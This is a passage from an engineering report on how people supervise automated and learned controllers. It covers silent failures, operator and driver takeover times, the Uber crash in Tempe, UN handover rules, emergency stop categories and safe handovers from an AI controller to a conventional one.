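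### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and doing it all day makes them worse at taking over.

Monitoring a system that is supposed to outperform people is logically as well as psychologically difficult. Bainbridge explained that if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". An automatic alarm does not solve the problem, because somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Nor does making operators write down readings, because people can copy numbers without taking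 them in.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. When the process then behaves strangely, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was misjudged. Failures also tend to require unusual actions, so an operator who is out of practice has to take over when the task demands more skill than usual.

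An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

When Bainbridge was writing, former manual operators were supervising the new automated plants, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have their skills. Yokkaichi is at the same stage, since the first operators to watch the learned controller had run the column by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

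This argument rests on reasoning and a few earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and computers have changed greatly since 1983. Computers that detect their own failures more reliably could weaken the argument, but not its point about silent failures, which are by definition the ones the computer has not detected.

### Silent failures in a driving simulator

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested how people respond when an automated car misses a hazard and gives no warning. They put 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42 and familiar with such systems, in a moving simulator for a drive through a city. The car appeared to drive itself but failed six times. In three cases the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

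Half of the drivers drove by day and half at night. Wang and colleagues also divided them into four display groups. One group saw an ordinary windscreen. Another saw coloured boxes projected around the objects the car had detected. A third saw a green line showing where the car planned to go in the next few seconds, and the fourth saw both. When the car's system failed, the box around the hazard was missing, or the green line ran straight into the hazard, or both.

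Drivers took over in 186 cases (85.5%) and did nothing in 32. That makes 218 cases, but 48 drivers with six failures each should have produced 288. A takeover counted as a success if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of its travel between the first sign of the hazard and the moment of collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the scene, and the study gives no separate collision rate. On average, drivers acted about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened, so some of the successes might have ended in a crash on a real road.

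Adjusted for the other factors in the statistical model, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, though with so few drivers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 40. The odds were about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones.

The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect through awareness. Drivers with any of the three displays reported greater awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported greater awareness took over more often. The boxes alone raised awareness most, and adding the green line seemed to reduce the benefit. However, the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had turned out, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to remember having been alert. The paper is also inconsistent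 about awareness at night. The results show that it was lower, but the discussion describes it as higher and uses that to argue for a "night-time vigilance effect".

Both displays with the green line increased drivers' trust in the car, which may not be good when the car is about to fail.

People would probably do worse than 85.5% on ordinary roads. These drivers missed about one failure in seven even though they had already practised with one silent failure and then met another every few minutes. They were also fairly young and knew that they were in an experiment.

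### AI advice in a simulated control room

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable experiment in which 47 chemical engineering graduate students ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the student had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, a cooling problem set off a flood of alarms.

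All the students had alarms and written procedures on screen. About half also had an AI system that identified the cause of the trouble, sometimes before the alarm, and recommended what to do. When a valve needed an exact setting, a reinforcement learning program suggested one. The students were free to ignore the advice.

The students with AI support reacted sooner, restored the plant faster, followed the correct procedure more closely and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing and would do next. Eye-tracking showed that during critical alarms they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. Outcomes for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were much the same in both groups.

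The evidence on awareness is somewhat inconsistent. The paper's abstract says awareness improved, which contradicts the comparison between the groups. Among students who had the AI, those who followed it more closely scored higher on one awareness measure. The AI's advantages also shrank during the flood of alarms. Accuracy fell and workload rose, apparently because the students struggled to follow precise suggestions while so much else was happening.

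Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in which 32 graduate students used a system for identifying abnormal events in a nuclear power plant. The system reduced errors and decision time by about a quarter. Neither result is surprising if the advice is good. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as optimal, so their experiment does not show what its participants would have done if the AI had been wrong. Skitka and colleagues' results suggest that some would have followed the wrong advice, and lower awareness would have made the mistake harder to spot.

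### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The best account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on its second lap of a fixed route, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. It was going about 45 mph (72 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman.

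| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle outside its path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Looking down |
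| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle fully in its path, suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The system had detected something more than five seconds before the crash, but it did not correctly predict where the woman was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous movement. It reported no sensor or system fault during the trip.

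Uber had programmed the one-second suppression of braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert the operator that the second had begun. If the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it would slow the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

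Each of the three ways of noticing a failure was either missing or too late. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's system gave its alert a fifth of a second before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for about five seconds.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but the company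 rarely checked whether operators were following its rules.

The operator had been glancing at the phone throughout the trip, so the 19 minutes are not an example of the gradual loss of attention that laboratory studies found after 20 or 30 minutes. The crash also did not depend on machine learning alone, since suppressing braking and deleting tracking history were design decisions. It does show that a working override may not prevent a crash when the rest of the system relies on it, because the operator could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel.

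### What helps operators notice

Some evidence suggests that displaying what a controller perceives helps operators supervise it. Vu and colleagues cite a nuclear plant study in which operators supervised automation better when they could see which parts were running, how those parts worked and how they interacted. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which projecting a car's planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. Their own results are weaker, perhaps because drivers had to notice that a box was missing. Showing the controller's estimate next to independent evidence should work better. For example, an operator could see immediately that the level the controller is using differs from the reading on a separate gauge.

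Bainbridge's objection to such displays still applies. If a computer can calculate the correct range for a reading, it can also sound an alarm when the reading falls outside it. Operators will not keep watching a display for a failure that almost never happens.

Attention monitoring, in which a camera or other sensor checks whether the operator is watching, would probably have detected the operator's inattention in Tempe. After the crash, Uber began monitoring attention in real time and restored the second operator. The NTSB said that these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect. Attention monitoring can show where operators are looking but not whether they understand what they see. Abbas and colleagues instead used plant data, alarms and students' actions to predict which students would fail to control the plant. They report 95.8% accuracy during the flood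 of alarms. However, they identified which of the model's internal states meant "failure" by comparing its output with the students who had failed, so the method still needs to be tested on new operators.

Varied work might keep people engaged. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists supervise an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues recommend designing oversight as a stimulating job with real responsibility. This seems sensible, but they did not measure whether it helped people find more errors.

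Giving operators more to do also carries a risk, because the volunteers in Parasuraman's experiment missed failures only when they had other tasks. The extra work should therefore involve the process itself. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, with simulator practice where that is impractical. At Yokkaichi, operators could regularly adjust the two valves by hand, although this would use some extra steam. They would keep their skills and learn how the column was currently behaving. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the controller fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. That is different from planting test faults that operators know to expect.

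The most dependable improvement is to make silent failures set off an alarm. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor for unusual movements as well as readings outside their limits. For the leaking tank, an alarm set to sound when the valve is 65% open would go off on day 8, more than two weeks before the level began to fall. It would not detect the stuck sensor, because that failure left the valve where it was. Detecting that failure requires a second level sensor that the controller does not use.

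## Whether there is enough time to act

An independent level sensor can warn the operator that the tank is about to overflow. The warning helps only if the operator has time to work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out before the tank overflows.

### The response-time condition

Engineers in the process industries have a simple test for this. They first estimate the process safety time, which here means the time from the alarm limit to the harmful event if nobody acts. Within it they set a maximum allowable response time, by the end of which the operator must have finished acting. The operator can count as a safeguard only if

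detection time + decision time + action time ≤ maximum allowable response time

The condition comes from *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a guide to independent protection layers (IPLs) by three process safety consultants. Equipment delays also reduce the time the operator has to act. If the alarm sounds 30 seconds late and a motorised valve takes two minutes to close, the operator has two and a half minutes less. Operators who work next to the equipment must also be out of harm's way by the deadline.

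Detection alone can take up all the time available to act. Bridges and colleagues put the detection time at four hours or more when no alarm sounds and operators would find the problem only on rounds they make every four hours.

As a rule of thumb, they want the maximum allowable response time to be at most half the process safety time, which leaves the other half as a margin in case the estimates are wrong. They also want the operator to have more than 5 minutes if the whole response happens in the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant.

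Suppose a tank has an alarm at 80% full and overflows at 100%. The operator needs 11 minutes to respond: 1 to notice the alarm, 5 to decide what to do and 5 to do it, including the time the valve takes to close. If the level rises by 0.8 percentage points a minute, the tank overflows 25 minutes after the alarm. The operator needs less than half that time (12.5 minutes), so the operator is fast enough.

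Suppose the controller fails and drives the inlet valve fully open, so the level rises by 4 percentage points a minute. The tank overflows after 5 minutes, while the operator is still deciding what to do. An automatic shutdown set at 95% would act after 3 minutes and 45 seconds.

Lowering the alarm limit would not solve the problem. The operator needs a process safety time of at least 22 minutes, during which the level would rise by 88 percentage points. The alarm would have to sound at 12%, so it would be on whenever the tank was in normal use.

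### The controller's worst action

The operator took 11 minutes in both cases, and only the filling rate differed. With 20 points between the alarm and the overflow, half the process safety time is 10/r minutes, where r is the rise in points per minute. The operator's response fits within that time only if r is below about 0.9. Counting this operator as a safeguard therefore requires showing that the controller cannot make the tank fill faster than about 0.9 points per minute.

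The rate r should be the fastest rise in level that the pump, pipe and valve allow. Nobody can read a learned controller's rule, so the safe assumption is that it might command anything the equipment can do. The plant's ordinary records and the simulator could understate r, because they only show how fast the level rises when the controller is working, or when it fails in ways that somebody thought to simulate.

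A controller that moves several valves can also set several wrongly at once. Suppose the 4-point rise each minute already accounts for customers drawing off 1 point a minute. If the failed controller also shuts the outlet, the level rises by 5 points a minute and the tank overflows after 4 minutes. Analyzing each valve separately would miss this combined effect.

At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the column's two valves about every fifteen minutes. This suggests that the column drifts slowly in normal operation, but it doesn't show how fast trouble would develop with both valves in the worst position.

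Limits on the controller can give the operator more time. If a mechanical stop keeps the inlet valve from opening far enough to raise the level by more than 0.8 points a minute, the operator has 25 minutes again, whatever the controller commands. The fixed limits at Yokkaichi may have had this effect. Such a limit has to work even when the controller has failed, so a penalty in the controller's training is not enough on its own.

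### How long a diagnosis takes

Bridges and colleagues say that operators normally need less than a minute to decide how to respond to the kind of alarm a plant would count as a safeguard. They still allow 5 minutes for an unmistakable alarm in a simple process, and 10 minutes where the process is complex and the operator has to work out the cause. For both figures, they assume that operators have a troubleshooting guide and that someone is always near the alarm.

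The longer allowance comes from work on nuclear power stations that Alan Swain, a specialist in human error, published in 1983. His figures suggest that control-room staff have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have at least 10 minutes, and a 99% chance if they have 40. Cutting the error rate to a tenth takes four times as long. If the tank operator needed 40 minutes to decide, the whole response would take 46 minutes and the process safety time would have to be at least 92 minutes.

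These figures may not apply to a chemical plant. A nuclear emergency may be harder to diagnose than a high level in a tank, so 10 minutes may be more than an operator needs for the tank. On the other hand, the US nuclear regulator requires yearly tests of how operators handle abnormal situations, and such tests are uncommon in the chemical industry.

The 90% also covers diagnosis alone. Suppose an operator notices 95% of alarms, diagnoses 90% of those correctly and then carries out the right action 95% of the time. The response succeeds in

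0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

of cases, so the operator fails almost one time in five. This is about twice the one in ten that HSE typically assumes, and that Bridges and colleagues set as the most a plant may accept. If the nuclear figures did apply, 10 minutes for diagnosis would not be enough.

In the scoring method that Bridges and colleagues use, an operator who has only about two-thirds of the time a task normally takes is ten times as likely to fail. Someone who ordinarily fails one time in ten would then be expected to fail every time, and so would provide no safeguard. They also do not accept expert opinion alone as support for the one-in-ten figure if the operator has less than 15 minutes to notice, diagnose and act. The tank operator, with 12.5 minutes, meets the time condition, but the figure would still need support from a more detailed calculation or, better, drills.

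In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017), William Bridges wrote that operators often don't have time to consult a procedure once the alarm sounds, so the response has to become second nature. Many companies now put the instructions one click away on the control screen, but this helps only with faults that have written instructions.

### Faults nobody has seen before

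Bridges and colleagues give no decision time for a novel fault. If the operator would have to diagnose such a fault, the plant cannot count the operator as a safeguard in a layer of protection analysis, the calculation engineers use to decide which safeguards to rely on and how far each reduces the risk.

To claim that an operator fails only one time in ten, a plant needs a defined alarm, a written response, training, and evidence that operators complete the response in time. Nobody can write instructions for an unknown fault or measure how quickly operators deal with it. An operator might well solve the problem, but engineers have no basis for estimating how likely that is.

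An operator can sometimes act as a backup for a learned controller even though many of its failures will be new to everyone, because the operator does not always need to know why the controller failed. If the level passes 80% and the instruction is to close a separate inlet valve by hand, the operator can follow it whether the cause is a stuck sensor, a software fault or a strange strategy that the controller picked up in training. The high level and the response to it are familiar even when the cause is new, so operators can practise them.

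A plant cannot count an operator as a safeguard, however much time the operator has, if the right response depends on understanding the controller. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned a colleague about unfamiliar valve movements were in this position because, as far as the companies' accounts show, no measurement had crossed a limit.

This weakens the usual argument for keeping a person in charge, which is that people can handle situations the designers did not foresee. Process engineers give that ability no weight in their calculations. They do not deny that it exists, and Bridges and colleagues value operators for recognising false alarms and preventing needless shutdowns. But a plant should be safe enough without depending on an operator to work out an unforeseen problem, so that any success in doing so is extra protection.

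### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers of automated cars have seconds to act instead of minutes. Researchers define the time budget as the time from a warning to either a collision or the point where the automation can no longer cope. It is equivalent to the process safety time. Takeover time is the time from the warning, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first action.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times, each for a different experimental condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

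In studies that compared long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had the long one. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slow takeover does not necessarily mean that the driver could not have been faster. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, so the averages may understate how long a driver would take on the road, where a rare failure may be the first that driver has faced.

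Experiments may also underestimate how long drivers take to react, because the published averages leave out people who never reacted and nearly all the studies used simulators. But drivers in real cars are not always slower. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites reports of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and calculates an average time of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably testing the cars and watching the road closely, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a message would react.

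Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of drivers' takeover times rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the gap between the average driver and the slowest. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe to give drivers.

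Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h and warns the driver 7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, which is then about 233 metres away. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 69 metres, so the driver has to start braking within about 4.9 seconds of the warning.

Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took over after 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. The average driver would stop in time, but takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this experiment followed a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, nearly one driver in five would start braking too late. The drivers were under little pressure, and some would no doubt be quicker in an emergency. Even if that halved the failure rate, it would only just match the one in ten that HSE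 assumes for a plant operator.

### Taking the wheel and driving well

The chemical plant's condition is stricter than the usual measure in driving research, because it requires the operator to have finished acting. Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues say researchers generally identify this as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The car has barely begun to respond by then, and the driver may have chosen the wrong response, such as swerving into an occupied lane.

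Fast reactions can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds to take over, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers in that study had a poor grasp of the situation after 7 seconds, and later researchers doubted that this would be enough time for most drivers on real roads. Recommendations in the studies they list range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different speeds and situations and judged success differently.

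Liang and colleagues suggest looking at the takeover buffer, the time left in the budget after the driver's first input. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), drivers made their first input after 2.07 seconds on average when they had a 3-second budget, and after 3.08 seconds when they had 15 seconds. So the buffer grew from under 1 second to almost 12, and Wu and colleagues recommended the 15-second budget.

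Warnings can also come too early. Drivers may take a request to intervene as a false alarm if they see no reason for it, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that very long time budgets improve safety little further. They favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. This is sensible when the car can detect hazards far enough ahead, but it cannot give 10 seconds' notice of a hazard it detects only 3 seconds away.

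### Ten seconds under the United Nations rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule on handing control back to a driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h, without continuous input from the driver. When such a system can no longer continue, it must prompt the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. The prompt must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car stops itself, but it may not begin stopping until at least 10 seconds after the prompt starts. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

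The 10 seconds are a minimum waiting time, and safety does not depend on the driver reacting within them. On the log-normal assumption above, a little under 1% of the drivers who had been reading would not have reacted after 10 seconds, and the car would then stop. When the need for a handover is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. It needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the Regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre. The car must therefore make the request more than half a kilometre before the exit, unless it slows down while it waits.

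The Regulation requires the car to handle the shortest emergencies itself. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, steer around the obstacle. It must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements. This is much sounder than the arrangement in Tempe, where Uber's car suppressed its own braking for a second without alerting the operator.

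But the car has to detect that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it does not ask the driver to take over, so the driver does not get the 10 seconds and the car does not stop itself. The required self-checks should reduce the number of such failures, but they cannot find faults they were not designed to look for.

The waiting time appears to be unchanged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks amendments to the Regulation, lists four later supplements up to June 2025, and none of their summaries mentions a change to the waiting time.

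In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, the draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It reached the Secretary-General on 28 July, and governments have six months to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

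In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tighter handover rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A car would go straight to a safe fallback if there was not enough time for a handover. It would also hand over control gradually, and could take back full control if the driver was not controlling it safely. The driver would have to respond appropriately before the car treated them as ready. If adopted, these rules would directly address the gap between touching the wheel and driving well.

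### Supervising from a distance

A remote supervisor has two further delays to fit in. Pictures take time to arrive from the vehicle, and commands take time to travel back:

picture delay + detection time + decision time + action time + command delay ≤ maximum allowable response time

As a hypothetical example, suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the two network delays add up to 0.3 seconds. The car travels about 4 metres in that time. If the supervisor then needs 8 seconds to understand where the car is, what is around it and why it needs help, it travels another 111 metres. A supervisor who has just switched over from another vehicle starts with no knowledge of the scene, so understanding it could easily take longer than the network delays.

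Sharing a supervisor between vehicles adds waiting time. If 20 cars each ask for help once an hour, at random times, and each request takes a minute, the supervisor is busy for about a third of the time. About one request in three therefore has to wait.

How much any of this matters depends on the supervisor's job. A British paper for the United Nations working group, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds of remote support:

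- remote termination, which disables the automated driving features until someone restores them;
- fleet management, in which people observe the vehicles without driving them;
- remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the car continues to drive itself;
- remote driving, in which the person controls the car.

Network delay matters most in remote driving, because it affects every correction. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left is seeing where it was a moment ago. By the time the correction arrives, the car may need a different one, and it can start to weave from side to side. In remote assistance, a car that has stopped safely can wait a minute for advice about a blocked road, but advice that took a minute would come too late if the car were still moving towards a pedestrian.

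If the connection is lost, the supervisor cannot act at all. The British paper suggests that regulators might add requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive. They should, because a car that needs a remote person to prevent an imminent collision has no safeguard when the network fails or the supervisor is busy.

### The time scales at which a person can help

The time an operator needs to respond depends on the task, so there is no single cutoff for when to rely on a person and when to rely on automatic protection. Evidence from industrial plants and cars still supports rough limits, measured as the time from the warning to the harm.

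| Time available | What can be relied on |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Automatic protection only |
| 1 to 10 seconds | Automatic protection. An attentive driver may help, but some will be too late |
| 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Automatic protection in a plant. A driver may manage a simple, well-signalled handover if the car can stop itself |
| 10 to 30 minutes | A plant operator with a clear alarm and a practised response, if there is evidence that the response is fast enough |
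| Over 30 minutes | A plant operator, including for known faults that take some diagnosis |

The 10-minute limit follows from two rules of Bridges and colleagues. A control-room operator needs more than 5 minutes to respond, and the response may take up at most half of the process safety time. If someone has to go out into the plant, the limit doubles to 20 minutes. These limits are conventions with a safety margin, and operators in drills often finish sooner. An operator with 8 minutes should still try to stop the accident, but the plant's owner should not rely on the operator succeeding.

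A longer process safety time does not help if the operator learns of the failure only when the tank overflows, or if the fault is novel and nobody has decided in advance what the operator should do.

If an operator responds too slowly, the owner can simplify the response, slow the process down or install automatic protection. When the operator needs 60 seconds and the pressure becomes dangerous after 40, training will be enough only if it cuts the response by well over 20 seconds. Under the half rule, the whole response could take no more than 20 seconds, and Bridges and colleagues would not count it even then.

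## Whether the command takes hold and leads to a safe state

After an operator presses a stop button in time, the command still has to reach the valve or motor and prevail over whatever the controller is commanding. The plant or vehicle then has to end up in a safe state.

### From the button to the motor

The simplest emergency stop breaks a circuit. The motor gets its power through a contactor, a heavy electromagnetic switch that stays closed only while current flows through the button. Pressing the button interrupts that current, a spring opens the contactor, and the motor loses power even if the controller keeps commanding full speed. A broken wire in the button's circuit also stops the machine, so that fault is inconvenient rather than dangerous.

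A software stop button sends a request over a network to a program that has to receive it, give it priority and change the command to the motor. If that program runs on the same computer as the learned controller, a single crash can freeze the motor at its last setting and block the stop request. A watchdog, a timer that stops the machine when expected messages fail to arrive, gives partial protection, but it may crash too if it runs on the same computer. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically in this way if they detect no validation signal within a specified time.

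Software in the path is acceptable if it runs on separate equipment built for safety. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a Siemens design in which the button's signal goes to a safety-rated computer, which cuts the power through two contactors. If one contactor sticks, the other still opens. The calculated rates of dangerous failure are:

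| Part of the stop | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Safety computer and its input and output modules | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years. It covers only the equipment, and an operator who fails to press the button one time in ten is far less reliable. Engineers can calculate the equipment's failure rate, but they have no comparable figure for a stop that relies on an ordinary computer and a learned controller to carry it out.

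### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page by a maker of robot arms, summarises them:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

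A Category 0 stop depends least on the controller, but it is not always the fastest. A heavy drum might coast for two minutes after losing power but stop in ten seconds if its motor brakes it, which Category 1 allows. If the learned controller handles the braking, though, the stop depends on the system the operator is trying to override. A separate timer gets around this by cutting the power after, say, 12 seconds, whether or not the drum has stopped.

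After a Category 2 stop, the machine stays still only while its controls keep it still. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, machine builders may not use Category 2 to shut down a machine when there is danger. The Machinery Regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on for operational reasons, but only if the stopped condition is monitored and maintained.

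ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must override all other functions and last until someone resets it by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine. The stop must also end the hazardous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further human action. The person at the button should not have to consider the effects before pressing it.

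The off switch at Yokkaichi would fail those last two tests, because it led to a manual takeover and operators were unsure whether to use it. That is a reason not to call such a switch an emergency stop. It is not a criticism of the plant, because ISO 13850 applies to machinery and the switch was never meant as an emergency stop.

ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary protective measure and forbids designers to substitute it for safeguards. The Machinery Regulation also calls it a backup. This makes sense because an unguarded machine may crush someone's hand before anyone can reach the button. A supplier who presents an off switch as the main safeguard on a learned controller claims more for it than machine-safety engineers claim for a certified emergency stop.

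### Handing the valve back

Many overrides are meant to keep the process running without the learned controller. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain that people can shut down an AI system at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre, and that broader shutdowns may cause more disruption. In a plant, the narrowest intervention is to disconnect the learned controller and have a conventional controller operate its valve.

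Even this takes preparation. The conventional controller for the water tank, without its rate-of-change term, follows the rule

opening = 50% + 40% × e + I

where e is again the error in metres and I is the accumulated term. Suppose the learned controller is holding the level at 1.9 metres, slightly below target, with the valve 70% open. If the conventional controller has been idle with I at zero, it will command 54% as soon as it takes over, and the valve will jump by 16 percentage points.

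Letting the conventional controller run in the background can make the jump worse, because it keeps accumulating an error it cannot correct. If the integral term I grows by 0.1 points per second for each metre of error, an hour at 1.9 metres adds 36 points. The valve would then jump to 90%.

The standard solution is to make the idle controller track the valve. It continually works backwards from the actual opening to the value of I that would have produced it:

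I = 70% − 50% − 4% = 16%

The conventional controller then starts at 70% and adjusts from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

Bumpless transfer is right for a planned handover, but after a failure it can keep the valve in the wrong position. Suppose the learned controller has driven the valve fully open, and the level has reached 2.6 metres by the time the operator switches over. Tracking has set I to 74%, so the conventional controller also starts with the valve fully open. The accumulated term begins closing it at only 3.6 percentage points a minute, though this speeds up as the level rises. With I at zero, the valve would have jumped straight to 26%, and a jump is appropriate in this case. An emergency handover should therefore start from a preset safe value, or close the valve first.

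No starting value will help if the conventional controller cannot handle the state in which it receives the process. A learned controller trained to save energy may run a process closer to its limits than engineers intended when they tuned the conventional loops. At Yokkaichi, the fallback had to be a person. A plant owner can test the conventional controller in a simulator by switching to it from the worst states the learned controller can reach. Tighter limits on the learned controller also help because they exclude some of those states.

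### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a reactor's controller does not stop the chemical reaction inside. Suppose a reactor holds 2,000 kg of liquid that releases 100 kilowatts of heat, which cooling water carries away. If the stop button also stops the cooling pump, the liquid starts to warm by about 1.5°C a minute, assuming it takes 2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram by 1°C. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise. This one would release heat twice as fast within about five minutes, and its temperature would keep rising faster.

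The right response is to shut off the feed and keep the cooling on. Engineers can build part of this into the valves by using springs that close the feed valve and open the cooling valve when power is lost. The cooling pump still needs a separate power supply that the stop button does not cut.

A car in the fast lane of a motorway needs working controls to stop safely. If it loses power, it coasts to a halt in front of traffic that may be travelling at 33 metres a second. To reach the hard shoulder, it needs steering, some drive power and a view of the neighbouring lanes for perhaps another half a minute. If the fault is in the system that detects other vehicles, the car may be unable to get there without the driver.

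An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all, so an override can only transfer control to the pilots or to simpler automation.

The Machinery Regulation requires that losing power or a network connection not lead to a hazardous situation, and that no moving part fall as a result. This is a reasonable demand for a robot arm, which can have brakes on its joints, but it is much harder for a walking robot to meet.

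### A robot that needs power to stand

If a walking humanoid robot loses power, it falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied how to stop one safely. Their robot, a Unitree G1, carried small cubes between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. Conveyors enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side.

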